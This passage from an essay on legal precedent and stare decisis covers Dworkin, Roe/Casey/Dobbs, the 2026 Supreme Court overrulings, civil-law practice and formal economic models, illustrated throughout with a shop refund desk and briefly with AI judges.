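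He also compares the options for only one case at a time. If only one answer is right, departing from the precedent guarantees exactly one mistake across the two cases, while following it produces either none or two. If the precedent is equally likely to be right or wrong, the expected number of mistakes is the same either way, but following a wrong precedent can lead to more mistakes in later cases.

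### Dworkin's integrity

Dworkin's argument, which Peters sets out in detail, starts with a hypothetical public in which half the people think abortion is always wrong and half think women should always be free to choose it. As a compromise, the legislature allows abortion only for women born in odd-numbered years. Dworkin calls this a checkerboard law and expects almost everyone to find it offensive.

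He argues that justice doesn't explain the offence. Whichever side is right, the compromise produces less injustice than a complete victory for the wrong side. The unequal treatment can't be decisive either, because if we could rescue only some of a tyrant's prisoners, justice would hardly require us to rescue none. The offence also doesn't come from legislators voting for something they think unjust, since the law would be just as offensive if a computer had written it from opinion polls.

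Dworkin infers that we must care about something else, much as astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from the movements of other planets. He calls it integrity, the requirement that government "speak with one voice". A judge should look for the principles that make the best sense of the law as a whole, including past decisions, and apply them to the new case. Integrity always counts for something, though justice can outweigh it.

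A refund desk that paid for snapped hinges only on odd-numbered orders would have a checkerboard policy. A desk with noisy verdicts may produce much the same pattern of refunds and refusals, even though nobody chose it.

Peters thinks ordinary injustice explains what is wrong with checkerboard laws. Dworkin judges justice by outcomes alone, but Peters thinks a decision is also unjust if it rests on irrelevant grounds, and a woman's year of birth is irrelevant to whether she should be able to have an abortion. I find this more convincing than appealing to a separate ideal, at least for checkerboard laws that divide people by an arbitrary fact.

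Peters also doubts that a standard for legislatures suits courts. A legislature can rewrite a whole area of law at once, so it can make the law both better and more coherent. A judge can change only a small part of the law at a time, while other judges change other parts. If most of the old decisions are unjust, a judge who decides the next case justly will make the law less coherent. The objection applies less to a shop, whose head office can quickly rewrite the whole refund policy.

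### What a past decision binds later judges to

People who agree that precedent is binding still disagree about which part of a decision binds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three accounts, which give different answers about Carla, whose hinge snapped in ordinary use within 30 days, but after she had glued it.

| What binds | What the desk takes from Amira's case | What the desk may do about Carla |
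|---|---|---|
| A rule | The shop pays for any hinge that snaps in ordinary use within 30 days. | It must pay her, unless it has the power to add an exception. |
| An underlying principle | The shop is responsible for bad manufacture. | It may refuse her if this principle doesn't cover a hinge she had repaired. |
| A judgment on the balance of reasons | The reasons for paying Amira outweighed the reasons against. | It may refuse her if her repair is a strong enough new reason. |

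Treating precedents as rules makes decisions easiest to predict, but it fits badly with what courts do. Even a lower court can distinguish a higher court's decisions. If precedents are rules, junior judges can rewrite their superiors' rules by adding exceptions. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, two defenders of strict rules whom Stevens discusses, accept the conflict and would abolish distinguishing.

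The principle account explains distinguishing more naturally, since it lets a judge depart from an earlier decision wherever the justification for that decision does not apply. But courts also distinguish cases when the old justification still applies and a new consideration outweighs it. The account would also make a decision binding far beyond its ruling, in every case its justification covers.

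On the balance-of-reasons account, which Horty's reason model makes precise, any judge may depart from an earlier decision because of a new fact, but must assume that the earlier case was decided correctly. The judge can't use a difference such as the colour of Ben's kettle as an excuse, because it doesn't make his claim any weaker than Amira's. The account requires judges to compare the strength of reasons across cases, and Alexander doubts that they generally can.

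### Precedent and analogy

Suppose Dan's toaster lever snaps. If Amira's ruling covers only hinges, it doesn't bind the desk in his case, but he can argue by analogy that the same reasons apply. An analogy is only one consideration among others, and closer cases make it stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that if people can lawfully consent to a tattoo, they can probably consent to decorative branding. Boxing is a much weaker analogy for sadomasochism, although both involve deliberate injury.

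Judges may also refuse to extend a decision simply because they think it was wrong. For centuries the common law held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. By the twentieth century many people found the rule indefensible, and nobody suggested extending it to unmarried couples. But a judge can't distinguish a precedent on the ground that it was wrong. If paying Amira now seems a mistake, the desk could therefore refuse Dan. But if her ruling binds the desk, it would still have to pay Ben until someone with the power to overrule that ruling did so.

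## When does the law stand by a decision it believes was wrong?

Stare decisis changes a result only when the later court thinks the earlier one made a mistake. A court that agrees with the earlier decision would rule the same way without it, and an undecided court may use it as a tie-breaker without any duty to do so. At the refund desk, the rule starts to matter when the desk doubts that Amira should have received a refund.

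Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic defence of standing by a wrong decision in his dissent in *Burnet v. Coronado Oil* (1932). He wrote that in most matters it is more important that a rule of law "be settled than that it be settled right". In *Precedent and Reliance*, the law professor Randy Kozel (2013) points out that Brandeis argued in the same opinion for correcting mistakes about the Constitution. The Supreme Court overruled the majority's decision six years later.

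*Kimble v. Marvel* (2015) is a purer case of a court putting settled law ahead of getting the law right. Stephen Kimble had sold Marvel his patent on a Spider-Man toy that shot foam string, in return for royalties with no end date. Under a 1964 precedent, nobody can collect royalties on a patent after it expires. Kimble argued that the precedent rested on bad economics, but he lost his royalties. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion kept the precedent without defending its economics. She wrote that stare decisis means "sticking to some wrong decisions".

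A court doesn't have to stand by every decision it believes was wrong, so it needs some way to choose which ones to keep. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, Frederick Schauer argues that, at a minimum, a court must have a better reason to overrule a decision than it would have needed to decide the question differently the first time, because otherwise the precedent has no force.

### The factors, and two answers about *Roe*

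US courts have no formula for deciding when to stand by a decision they believe was wrong. The factors they consider vary from one opinion to the next, but judges usually ask how well the earlier court reasoned, whether other judges can apply its rule, who has relied on it, and whether the facts or the surrounding law have changed.

The Supreme Court has asked these questions about the same precedent twice and reached opposite results. *Roe v. Wade* (1973) held that the Constitution protects a right to abortion, and that states may not ban it before the fetus can survive outside the womb. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court kept that limit but replaced *Roe*'s detailed scheme with a test of whether a law places an "undue burden" on women. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), it overruled both decisions.

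| Factor | *Casey*, keeping *Roe*'s central rule | *Dobbs*, overruling it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The authors allowed that some of them might have doubts, but thought precedent outweighed those doubts. | *Roe* got the history wrong and never justified its dividing line. |
| Workability | Judges could apply a simple limit on what states may ban. | Judges could not agree on what makes a burden "undue". |
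| Reliance | For two decades, people had made choices about their lives on the assumption that abortion was available. | Courts can't measure such a general effect, and people can adjust their plans quickly. |
| Changed law | No later decision had undermined *Roe*. | The abortion cases had distorted other areas of law. |
| Changed facts | Medicine had moved the date of survival earlier, which didn't affect the principle. | No change was necessary, because *Roe* was wrong from the start. |

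The two entries for workability are about different rules. *Casey* found *Roe*'s limit workable, while *Dobbs* mostly criticized the test that *Casey* introduced.

The dissenters in *Casey* accused the majority of keeping little more than *Roe*'s outer shell. They had a point, since the Court upheld most of Pennsylvania's restrictions and overruled parts of two decisions that had struck down similar ones. The justices in the majority also worried that the Court would lose public respect if it gave in to political pressure. They described *Roe* as carrying a "promise of constancy", although, as Kozel notes, they thought the promise would lapse if people's understanding of the issue changed fundamentally.

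The *Dobbs* majority replied that judges shouldn't decide cases by predicting how the public will react. It also cited *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which overruled precedent to reject racial segregation in schools. The majority argued that segregation was wrong on the day the Court first approved it, and that the Court should not have had to wait for new facts to say so. The three dissenters answered that *Brown* rested on changes in law and fact, whereas nothing relevant had changed since *Casey* except the Court's membership.

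They disagreed about whether a bad enough mistake is sufficient reason to overrule a decision. If it is, stare decisis gives little protection to the most disputed decisions, because their opponents usually think they are very wrong. If it isn't, a terrible decision can survive as long as it remains workable and people depend on it. Chief Justice John Roberts wanted a middle course in *Dobbs*. He would have upheld Mississippi's ban on abortion after 15 weeks by discarding the rule that states can't ban abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb, without deciding whether any right to abortion remained.

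### Who else could fix the mistake?

American judges hold more firmly to precedents about statutes than to precedents about the Constitution. If the Supreme Court misreads a statute, Congress can pass a new one to correct the mistake. Correcting a misreading of the Constitution takes an amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Brandeis called correction by legislation "practically impossible" in constitutional cases, so if the Court doesn't fix such mistakes, probably nobody will. Kozel cites legal scholar William Eskridge's ranking, which gives statutory precedents the strongest protection, followed by common-law precedents and then constitutional ones.

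The Supreme Court relied partly on this reasoning in *Kimble*. Congress had passed up several chances to reverse the 1964 patent ruling, and Kagan told the ruling's critics to take their complaints to Congress.

The argument assumes that Congress can act. Congress may leave a decision alone because it approves, but also because members are busy, deadlocked or expecting a veto. Someone who loses under a misread statute may therefore wait just as long for a correction as someone who loses under a misread constitution.

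### The decisions of 2026

The US Supreme Court overruled two constitutional precedents on consecutive days in June 2026. The first, *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), had let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. The Court overruled it 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

Roberts, writing for the majority, found that every factor counted against the precedent. The 1935 Court had described the commission's powers as only partly legislative or judicial and not executive at all, but later decisions treated the same kinds of power as executive. He also listed five views of which agencies the precedent covered. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that Congress had understood the precedent well enough to create dozens of agencies that relied on it.

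Since 1935 the Court had applied the precedent to another commission only once, in 1958. Roberts took this as a sign that the Court had retreated from the precedent, while Sotomayor thought that few disputes had reached the Court because the rule was clear.

Their sharpest disagreement was over reliance. Within weeks of the 1935 decision, the House of Representatives had amended a bill to give members of a new labour board the same protection. Roberts answered that Congress can't legitimately rely on a decision that let it take power belonging to the president. Sotomayor wrote that this "gets stare decisis backwards", and she has the better argument. The Court has no reason to overrule a decision that was right, so reliance matters only when the decision was wrong. A court that discounts reliance because the decision was wrong therefore removes reliance from the test. Roberts could say that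 his argument applies only when one branch of government takes power from another, but that doesn't address the companies and citizens who had also planned around independent agencies. He answered that their more important interest was in knowing whom to blame when government goes wrong.

The next day, in *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court (2026) overruled a 2001 decision that had upheld limits on how much political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. The majority used a different list of factors: how badly wrong the decision was, what effects it had, and who relied on it. It said later campaign-finance cases had already rejected all the main supports of the 2001 decision. It gave no weight to the reliance of outside groups because, in its view, the limits on parties had given those groups an unfair advantage. Political action committees raised $15.7 billion in the 2024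 election cycle, while the parties raised $2.7 billion.

Formal overrulings are still rare. *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* (Hennen, Pew Research Center, 2026) counts 21 in the 1,471 cases of the 2005–2024 terms, or 1.4%. The rate was 2.0% in the previous twenty terms and 2.1% in the twenty before those. These figures don't show how often a precedent survives a challenge, because in most cases nobody asks the Court to overrule anything.

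They also miss precedents that the Court weakens without overruling. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, the Supreme Court said it needed only to "update" a 40-year-old test for claims that an electoral map is unfair to minority voters. The National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering* lists social change in the South and the use of computers to draw alternative maps among the Court's reasons. Steve Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor, told reporters that the ruling "largely neuters a precedent without formally overruling it", according to a story carried by the Texas television station KVIA.

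The precedent in *Callais* interpreted a statute, and the Court claims to protect such precedents most. Strong protection may encourage judges to narrow a decision when they can't easily justify overruling it. Lower courts and the public then have to work out how much of the old rule is left.

### Kozel's proposal

Justices who disagree about how to read the Constitution will also disagree about which precedents are wrong, and how badly. In *Settled Versus Right* (2017), Kozel proposes precedent as a second-best solution to this problem. Without agreeing on the right theory, the justices can each set aside some of their own views in favour of what the Court has already decided. The law would then stay more consistent as judges come and go, which Kozel thinks would strengthen the Court's legitimacy. In his account, the justices are bound mainly by the earlier court's holding, not by its remarks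 on questions it didn't have to decide.

Schauer supports the proposal and sees nothing wrong with precedent making judges ignore relevant differences. A pass/fail course also ignores relevant differences when it gives the same grade to an excellent student and a barely adequate one. His example from the Court is Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented in 1965 when his colleagues recognised a married couple's right to use contraception. Eight years later, Stewart accepted that decision as binding and relied on it when he voted with the majority in *Roe*, despite the obvious differences between contraception and abortion.

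Stewart was unusual. Schauer reports that most studies of the justices' votes find that precedent rarely explains how they vote, even though their opinions cite it constantly. He reads Kozel as recommending a practice, and hopes that lawyers, scholars and journalists could encourage it by praising judges who follow it. But a justice who defers while colleagues don't loses influence to them, so the proposal needs most of the Court to take part. The proposal also fits poorly with a test that depends on how badly wrong a precedent was, because the justices can't agree on that.

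In his earlier article, Kozel also asks why the Court should protect people who relied on a decision it later overrules. The Court has always warned that it may overrule its decisions, so these people could have taken precautions or bought insurance, as they do against other risks. Kozel doesn't find a fully convincing answer. He suggests that courts should instead consider how much future disruption an overruling would cause to society as a whole.

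Asking that question in *Slaughter* would have avoided the dispute over whether Congress's reliance was legitimate. The Court would have had to estimate the upheaval from putting dozens of agencies under the president's direct control and weigh it against the value of correcting the mistake. Kozel admits that this approach might give too little weight to fairness to people who relied on the old rule.

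### Britain before and after 1966

In 1898 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that it was bound by its own decisions, so only Parliament could correct its mistakes. The judges abandoned this rule in a Practice Statement of July 1966. They would still treat past decisions as normally binding, but would depart from one "when it appears right to do so". They said they would consider the danger of upsetting contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements that people had already made, and the special need for certainty in criminal law.

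The House of Lords used the new power cautiously. In *Jones v Secretary of State for Social Services* (1972), most of the seven judges thought an earlier decision about industrial-injury benefits was wrong, but the House did not overrule it.

The House of Lords moved much faster in *R v Shivpuri* (1986). A year earlier, it had quashed the conviction of a woman who bought a video recorder that she believed was stolen, because the prosecution couldn't show that it was. Shivpuri had handled a harmless powder that he believed was an illegal drug. The House overruled its earlier decision and upheld his conviction. Lord Bridge, who had been in the majority the first time, thought it best to correct a serious error quickly. He also didn't think people would have relied on the earlier decision, because someone who believes he is committing a crime isn't counting on a ruling that he is innocent.

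### One decision or a settled line?

Most of continental Europe has civil-law systems, in which a written code is the main source of law and a single past decision generally does not bind later courts. Article 5 of the French Civil Code forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case. Courts give weight instead to *jurisprudence constante*, a settled line of decisions that all go the same way. Spain's Civil Code refers to doctrine that the Supreme Court has repeatedly laid down, and Spanish lawyers have traditionally looked for at least two decisions. Louisiana, whose private law has French and Spanish roots, also gives considerable weight to a uniform series of rulings.

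The contrast is weaker in practice than in theory. Lower courts in these countries usually follow the highest court, if only because it would otherwise reverse them. Some individual decisions are binding, such as those of Germany's Constitutional Court. If one panel of Germany's highest civil and criminal court wants to depart from another panel's ruling, and the other panel stands by its ruling, a larger panel decides the question.

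Under the civil-law approach, Amira's refund alone would give Ben no claim, but a year of refunds for snapped hinges would. A single mistake therefore does less damage, but the first few customers have little protection against getting different answers. If twenty judges considered the question afresh and agreed, that is good evidence that they were right, but if nineteen of them copied the first, their agreement is hardly better evidence than one decision.

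### People who lost under the old rule

Overruling a decision also creates an inconsistency, between people whose cases ended before the change and those whose cases ended after it. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Supreme Court overruled a 1972 precedent and held that states can't convict someone of a serious crime unless the jury is unanimous. A jury had convicted Evangelisto Ramos by ten votes to two, so he was entitled to a new trial. A divided Louisiana jury had also convicted Thedrick Edwards, who was serving a life sentence, but his ordinary appeals had ended years before. In *Edwards v. Vannoy* (2021), the Court refused to apply the new rule to him.

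The two men were treated differently because one case was still open and the other was closed. Since 1987, the Court has applied new rules of criminal procedure to every case still on direct appeal, even if the trial took place under the old rule. Federal courts don't reopen closed cases for new procedural rules, only for substantive ones, such as a rule that the state can't punish the conduct at all. States can be more generous. Oregon, the only other state that still allowed divided juries in 2020, extended *Ramos* to its closed cases in 2022.

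The case for finality is that a fair retrial may be impossible after witnesses have died or forgotten what they saw, and that no judgment would be secure if each change in the law reopened old ones. These reasons are weaker when the defendant is still in prison because of a procedure the court now rejects.

Civil judgments are also hard to reopen. In *Federated Department Stores v. Moitie* (1981), a trial court had dismissed seven similar price-fixing lawsuits against department stores. Five of the plaintiffs appealed and won after the Supreme Court clarified the law in a separate case. The other two had filed new suits instead of appealing, and the Court held that the original dismissals barred them. As with the Texas exam appeals, people in the same position got different results because only some had challenged the first decision.

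A court can overrule a precedent prospectively, applying the new rule only to later events. This protects people who relied on the old rule, and so removes one of the main reasons for keeping a bad precedent. But the person who persuaded the court to change the law then doesn't benefit from the new rule, which gives others little reason to challenge a precedent.

Some courts have applied a new rule only to future events, with an exception for the person who sued. In 1959 the Illinois Supreme Court ended school districts' immunity from negligence claims, but only for future accidents and for Thomas Molitor, the injured child who had brought the case. The court later had to extend the exception to the other children hurt in the same bus crash, because it could hardly defend compensating one passenger and not the others.

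The US Supreme Court began experimenting with prospective overruling in the 1960s but has largely given it up. Under *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), once the Court applies a new rule of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must apply it in all open civil cases. The House of Lords said in 2005 that it might overrule prospectively in an exceptional case, but declined to do so in the case before it.

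A shop with good records has an easier remedy. If it decides it wrongly refused refunds for snapped hinges, it can find the customers it turned away and pay them. If it decides the refunds were the mistake, it can stop paying new claims, but taking the money back from Amira would be harder to justify, since she may have spent it on another kettle.

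## What do formal models say about consistency and error correction?

Courts weigh the harm of an old mistake against the disruption of correcting it, but they have no agreed weights. Economists and legal scholars have built formal models that define this trade-off exactly. In several of them, a court does better if it sometimes follows a decision it knows to be wrong. Each model relies on a specific reason for following such a decision, such as saving work or helping people coordinate, so its result applies to other judges only if that reason applies to them too.

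### The cost of a consistent mistake

Suppose a grader's scores have a fixed bias b, plus noise that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. The average squared error is then

mean squared error = b² + σ²

A grader who must follow a precedent that is 2 points too low gives every essay of the same quality the same score, with a squared error of 4. A second grader who marks each essay afresh, with no bias and a standard deviation of 1.5, is more accurate, with an average squared error of 2.25.

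But the second grader also gives equal essays different scores. The expected squared gap between two such scores is 2σ², or 4.5, because each score has its own noise. If a school gives squared gaps a weight of w relative to squared error, the first grader's total penalty is 4 and the second's is 2.25 + 4.5w, so the first is preferable only if w is above about 0.39. This threshold also depends on squaring, which gives large errors more weight. If the school uses unsquared errors and gaps instead, and the noise follows a bell curve, the threshold is about 0.47.

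This comparison assumes that someone knows the precedent is 2 points off. If the precedent is the second grader's first score, nobody knows its error, and its expected squared error is also 2.25. Following it is then as accurate on average as marking afresh and removes the gaps, so it is better whenever consistency has any positive weight. But about 18% of the time the first score will be at least 2 points off, and every later essay of that quality will get the same error. It is difficult to decide what to do once someone notices the error.

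### Which court, and what kind of mistake?

Kornhauser's *An Economic Perspective on Stare Decisis* (1989) shows that the case for following a wrong decision depends on how the court is organised and how the mistake came about. It describes four simplified courts, each with an equivalent at a refund desk.

| Court | At the refund desk | Case for following a decision that seems wrong |
|---|---|---|
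| One judge hears every case | One clerk who never leaves | Hardest to make |
| Judges serve one after another | A new clerk takes over each year | Easier, because a new clerk may have different values |
| Equal judges share the cases, one to each | Several clerks work through the same queue | Easier, because the outcome may depend on which clerk is free |
| Higher judges supervise lower ones | Head office supervises the clerks | Easiest, because there are more chances of error and managers have reasons to want uniformity |

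Kornhauser also distinguishes four sources of error:

- **Changed values.** A new clerk thinks the shop should be more generous, or has a different idea of which claims are alike.
- **A changed world.** Amira's refund was right when the manufacturer reimbursed the shop for broken hinges, but it has since stopped. Repeating the decision would be a mistake even though the original was not.
- **Better information.** The shop learns that these hinges snap only when people force the lid. Kornhauser treats this as a variant of the first two sources.
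- **Incompetence.** The clerks can't reliably tell a fault from misuse, so they would make fewer mistakes with a crude rule than by examining each kettle.

Judges' incompetence is an odd justification for precedent, because it is a reason to treat *unlike* cases alike. It also justifies precedent only if the first judge was trying to find a rule that suits the whole class of cases. If that judge was trying to get only one case right, and was bad at it, later judges have no reason to think the result will suit their own cases.

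Precedent is hardest to justify when there is only one judge. A judge with fixed principles will decide identical cases identically without it, so precedent makes a difference only if the judge's values change, the world changes or new information turns up, and those are all reasons to decide differently. Precedent also can't protect people from the luck of which judge they get, because everyone gets the same one.

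A noisy AI judge is more like Kornhauser's group of equals than a single judge, because each run resembles drawing a judge at random from the group. If a company upgrades its model every few months, the successive versions are like judges who serve one after another. The arguments for precedent in courts with multiple or successive judges may therefore apply to AI judges too.

### Coordination and the cost of changing habits

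Kornhauser's first model is a coordination game in which two drivers meet on a road and each chooses left or right. Each gets a payoff of 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Some judges would prefer everyone to drive on the left and others on the right, and drivers can't tell which judge they will get. If all the judges think either rule is better than confusion, each has a reason to follow whichever rule came first.

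This argument is strongest for a group of equal judges and does not apply to a single judge, because people can learn what that judge prefers. It also holds only if people care more about having a settled rule than about which rule it is. In another of Kornhauser's examples, the game has two stable outcomes. One is worth 5 to the first player and 3 to the second, and the other is worth 2 to the first and 5 to the second. A judge who favours the second player may prefer unsettled law to a settled rule that helps the first.

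Kornhauser thinks the argument suits contract and property law best. If buyers and sellers know who bears the risk of a defect, they can adjust the price, so it matters less which of them bears it. The argument is weaker for a dispute over a kettle that has already broken, because by then one side's gain is the other's loss.

His second model has a single judge whose values never change, so it deals with the hardest case. The judge has to choose a rule for accidents between drivers and pedestrians. Under a negligence rule, a driver pays only for accidents caused by careless driving. Under strict liability, even a careful driver usually pays. Whichever side doesn't pay will drive or walk too much. At first driving is much more valuable than walking, so negligence is the better rule. The value of walking then rises steadily until strict liability becomes better.

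If people could change their habits for free, the judge should switch rules on that date. But if changing is expensive, drivers may find it cheaper for a while to drive as much as before and pay for the accidents. Pedestrians, who no longer bear the cost of accidents, start walking more as soon as the rule changes. With more people walking and no fewer cars, the new rule can do more harm than the old one. The judge should then keep the outdated rule until drivers are ready to change.

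Kornhauser measures the strength of precedent by the length of this delay. In his example, precedent gives a single judge a reason to postpone a correction that depends entirely on how other people adjust. If nobody had planned around a grader's past scores, the grader would have no such reason to wait.

The same framework shows that predictability can be harmful. If neither drivers nor pedestrians know who will have to pay, both may hold back a little, which is sometimes closer to the ideal than what any settled rule would produce.

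When a rule can change by degrees, a judge can also correct it partway. Kornhauser cites a model by Lawrence Blume and Daniel Rubinfeld in which courts set a standard of care and people pay to adapt to it. The best policy in the model is to keep moving the standard towards the ideal without jumping all the way. Partial correction can work for the grader too, because moving the precedent up by one point reduces the squared error from 4 to 1, which is three-quarters of the possible improvement. It also creates a squared gap of only 1 between earlier and later students, compared with 4 for a full correction. A refund desk that must either pay or refuse cannot make partial corrections as easily.

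### Judges with opposite biases

The judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1921 that the eccentricities of judges balance one another, so the law ends up better than the individual judges who make it. *The Evolution of Precedent* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2005) tested this idea with a model of judges deciding dog-bite cases.

In the model, two facts determine whether a dog's owner should pay the victim: how aggressive the dog was and how little the victim provoked it. Each is a number from 0 to 1, and the owner should pay if they add up to at least 1. Courts can't apply that test exactly, so they use cut-offs. The first judge considers only aggressiveness and sets a cut-off for it. Some judges favour owners, some favour victims and some are neutral. Changing a precedent takes effort, so judges do it only if they think the precedent is bad enough.

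Judges who overrule a precedent replace its cut-off with their own. When the bench is moderately divided, judges who favour owners and judges who favour victims keep overruling each other, while neutral judges don't find it worth the effort. When the bench is more divided, neutral judges also overrule, but biased judges then overrule them too. On average, the law is no better than if the first decision had been permanent, and it is less predictable. The main exception is when neutral judges find it easier to change the law than biased ones do, perhaps because colleagues respect them more. The law can then settle on the best single cut-off, as long as the biased judges aren't too extreme.

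Distinguishing, where a later judge has to keep the first cut-off but can add others for provocation, works better. If judges are neutral and mistakes are equally harmful, the model's formulas imply that a rule based on aggressiveness alone gets 25% of cases wrong, and adding provocation halves that to 12.5%. Even with biased judges, distinguishing improves the law on average if the law is easy enough to change, because each change adds a relevant fact.

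This only partly supports Cardozo, because the biases don't cancel out within any one line of cases. Whether the remaining mistakes favour owners or victims depends entirely on the last judge to change the rule. An extreme first decision also does little to restrain the next judge. If the first judge makes every owner pay, a judge who strongly favours owners can rule that even the slightest provocation excuses them, which reverses the law without overruling anything. When changing the rule takes effort, judges with strong views may be the only ones who do it.

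The model also assumes that judges can introduce only relevant facts. If a desk could refuse Ben because his kettle is blue, that fact would add no information, and the average improvement might disappear.

### Saving the cost of a full investigation

*A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2010) models a single unbiased court that lasts forever and wants to decide cases correctly. The court must spend resources C to investigate a case properly, and a wrong decision causes a loss L. Each case is a point between 0 and 1, and conduct below some unknown threshold is acceptable. An investigation always reveals whether the case is above or below the threshold, which narrows the range where the threshold could be.

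The court never investigates every uncertain case. If it knows that 0.2 is acceptable and 0.8 is not, a case at 0.21 is almost certainly acceptable, so investigating it would be a waste. The court therefore decides cases near its precedents by extrapolation and investigates those in the middle.

Whether it ever learns the exact threshold depends on whether C is more than half of L. Halfway between the two nearest precedents, a guess is wrong half the time, so guessing costs L/2 on average. If an investigation costs less than that, the court keeps investigating until the law is fully accurate. If it costs more, investigating is worthwhile only while the answer will help with enough future cases. The court stops when the uncertain range is no wider than

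4(1 − δ)(2C − L) / (δL)

where δ is how much it values the next case relative to the present one. For example, suppose an investigation costs 60% as much as an error and δ is 0.9. The court stops when the uncertain range covers about 9% of all possible cases. It then lives with some wrong decisions because finding them would cost more than they do.

A court that follows this policy will sometimes treat like cases differently. In the paper's example, children and teenagers get hurt while trespassing in a sand pit. The court has held the owner liable for injuries to preschoolers who got past a badly kept fence (0.8), but not for injuries to drunken teenagers who ignored a tall fence and warning signs (0.2). It investigates cases between 0.4 and 0.6 and decides the rest by analogy, so the owner would lose a case at 0.62. Then the court investigates a case at 0.58, about eleven-year-olds who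 climbed a fairly good fence, and finds the owner not liable. The uncertain range is now 0.58 to 0.8, and the court investigates only between 0.64 and 0.74, so the owner would now win a case at 0.62.

Baker and Mezzetti conclude that strict equal treatment would prevent the court from using what it has learned. But in their model, the court never contradicts a case it has investigated. It changes its answer only in cases it decided by analogy, which suggests giving much more weight to carefully examined precedents. This is easy in the model because investigations are assumed to be always right. The model also leaves out anyone who relied on the earlier answer, such as a sand-pit owner who paid for a better fence.

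### Resisting the urge to be lenient

*Why Stare Decisis?* (Anderlini, Felli and Riboni, 2013) models courts that rule after people have already acted. The prospect of a strong patent encourages people to do research, but once an invention exists, the research is done and letting a rival copy it lowers prices. Each court is therefore tempted to excuse the copier, and inventors who expect this will do less research.

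In the model, each court's ruling is either tough or lenient. Precedent compels a tough ruling in some share of cases, and courts are free to choose in the rest. When a free court chooses a tough ruling, that share rises for later courts, while a lenient ruling leaves it unchanged. Without precedent, every court would be lenient, because its ruling would have no effect on later cases.

In the paper's numerical example, a tough ruling is worth 15 and a lenient one 5 when judged in advance. After the event, a tough ruling is still worth 15, but a lenient one is worth 20. Precedent initially compels toughness in 32% of cases. That share rises to 56% after one free court chooses to be tough, and to 75% after a second does. It stays there because another tough ruling would add only 12 points. With the example's discounting, that future benefit is worth 0.93, slightly less than the 1 that the court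 gains from being lenient now.

The law therefore improves but never becomes fully efficient. In the long run, the average ruling is worth 12.5 when judged in advance, compared with 5 without precedent and 15 if every court were tough. Progress is slow because each court would rather leave the tough ruling to a later one. Free courts are tough only 18% of the time at first, and 10% after the first tough ruling.

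A refund desk may face the same temptation when a sympathetic customer writes on day 32. Paying one late claim costs little, but customers who expect exceptions will take the deadline less seriously. In the model, however, only tough rulings set precedents. If lenient rulings also set them, one exception could oblige the desk to make many more, and precedent might make the problem worse.

### Compromise between judges who disagree

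*Stare decisis and judicial log-rolls* (Cameron, Kornhauser and Parameswaran, 2019) asks why judges who disagree would follow a common rule when nobody can force them to. In its introductory example, each case is a point on a scale. Judge L wants the plaintiff to win every case above 0, and Judge R only those above 1. Two disputed cases, at ¼ and ¾, are equally likely to arise, and either judge is equally likely to hear whichever one does. A judge who disagrees with a verdict suffers a loss equal to the distance between the case and that judge's own cut-off, no matter which judge decided the case.

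| Case | L's loss if the defendant wins | R's loss if the plaintiff wins |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | ¼ | ¾ |
| ¾ | ¾ | ¼ |

If both judges follow their own views, each judge's average loss is ¼. If they agree on a cut-off of ½, the defendant always wins the first case and the plaintiff always wins the second. Each judge's average loss then falls to ⅛, because each gives way in the case that matters less to them. Agreeing on the cut-off helps only because the judges mind some wrong verdicts more than others.

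Each judge is still tempted to break the agreement when a case comes up, especially one close to the shared cut-off, so the agreement lasts only if judges care enough about future cases. Suppose the two sides are equally strong and disagree on three-quarters of all cases, spread evenly over the disputed range. By the paper's formula, a cut-off of ½ lasts if judges value the next case at least 84% as much as the present one. If they disagree on only a third of cases, the figure rises to 92%. A more divided bench can therefore sustain the agreement more easily, because its members have more to lose if it collapses.

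Judges who aren't patient enough for full agreement may still reach a partial one, in which they decide the more extreme disputed cases by a common rule and follow their own views in the cases between. Cameron and colleagues think this could explain why some legal questions stay unsettled after hundreds of cases. They expect fuller agreement in areas where cases are frequent or especially important to judges.

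In the dog-bite model, by contrast, deeper divisions made the law less stable. The judges in that model ignored what their successors would do, whereas the judges here anticipate retaliation. A language model that decides each refund separately has no reason to bargain with later judges, so someone would have to impose the compromise on it. Head office could do that by announcing a cut-off of ½. The benefit comes from having a common rule, even if that rule doesn't come from an old case.

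### Many minds, or one verdict copied many times

The argument that precedents contain accumulated wisdom also has a mathematical version. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. If each of five independent judges is right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. The majority is more reliable only if the judges are right more often than not. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

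Vermeule (2007), in *Common-Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason*, doubts that this justifies deferring to a line of past decisions, at least in constitutional law. Later judges know how earlier decisions turned out, so they may be more competent than their predecessors. The judges may also have answered different questions, since the first had to find the best rule and the later ones also had to decide how much weight to give the first. His main objection is that a judge who sets precedent aside can defer to a statute instead, which is also the work of many minds. At a refund desk, the equivalent of the statute would be the shop's written policy.

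He also questions whether the judges in a line of precedent are independent. Judges can discuss a case and still be independent in the sense the theorem requires, as long as they make up their own minds. But if the other four of the five judges copy the first, the chance that their majority is right falls from 94% to 80%.

Copying can have this effect even when it is reasonable for each judge. Suppose each judge forms an impression that is right 80% of the time, and can see the earlier verdicts but not the impressions behind them. A second judge whose impression conflicts with the first verdict has evenly balanced evidence, and we assume this judge follows the impression. If the first two verdicts agree, a third judge should follow them even against a contrary impression, because two impressions outweigh one. The third verdict therefore adds no information, so the fourth judge and everyone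 after are in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade.

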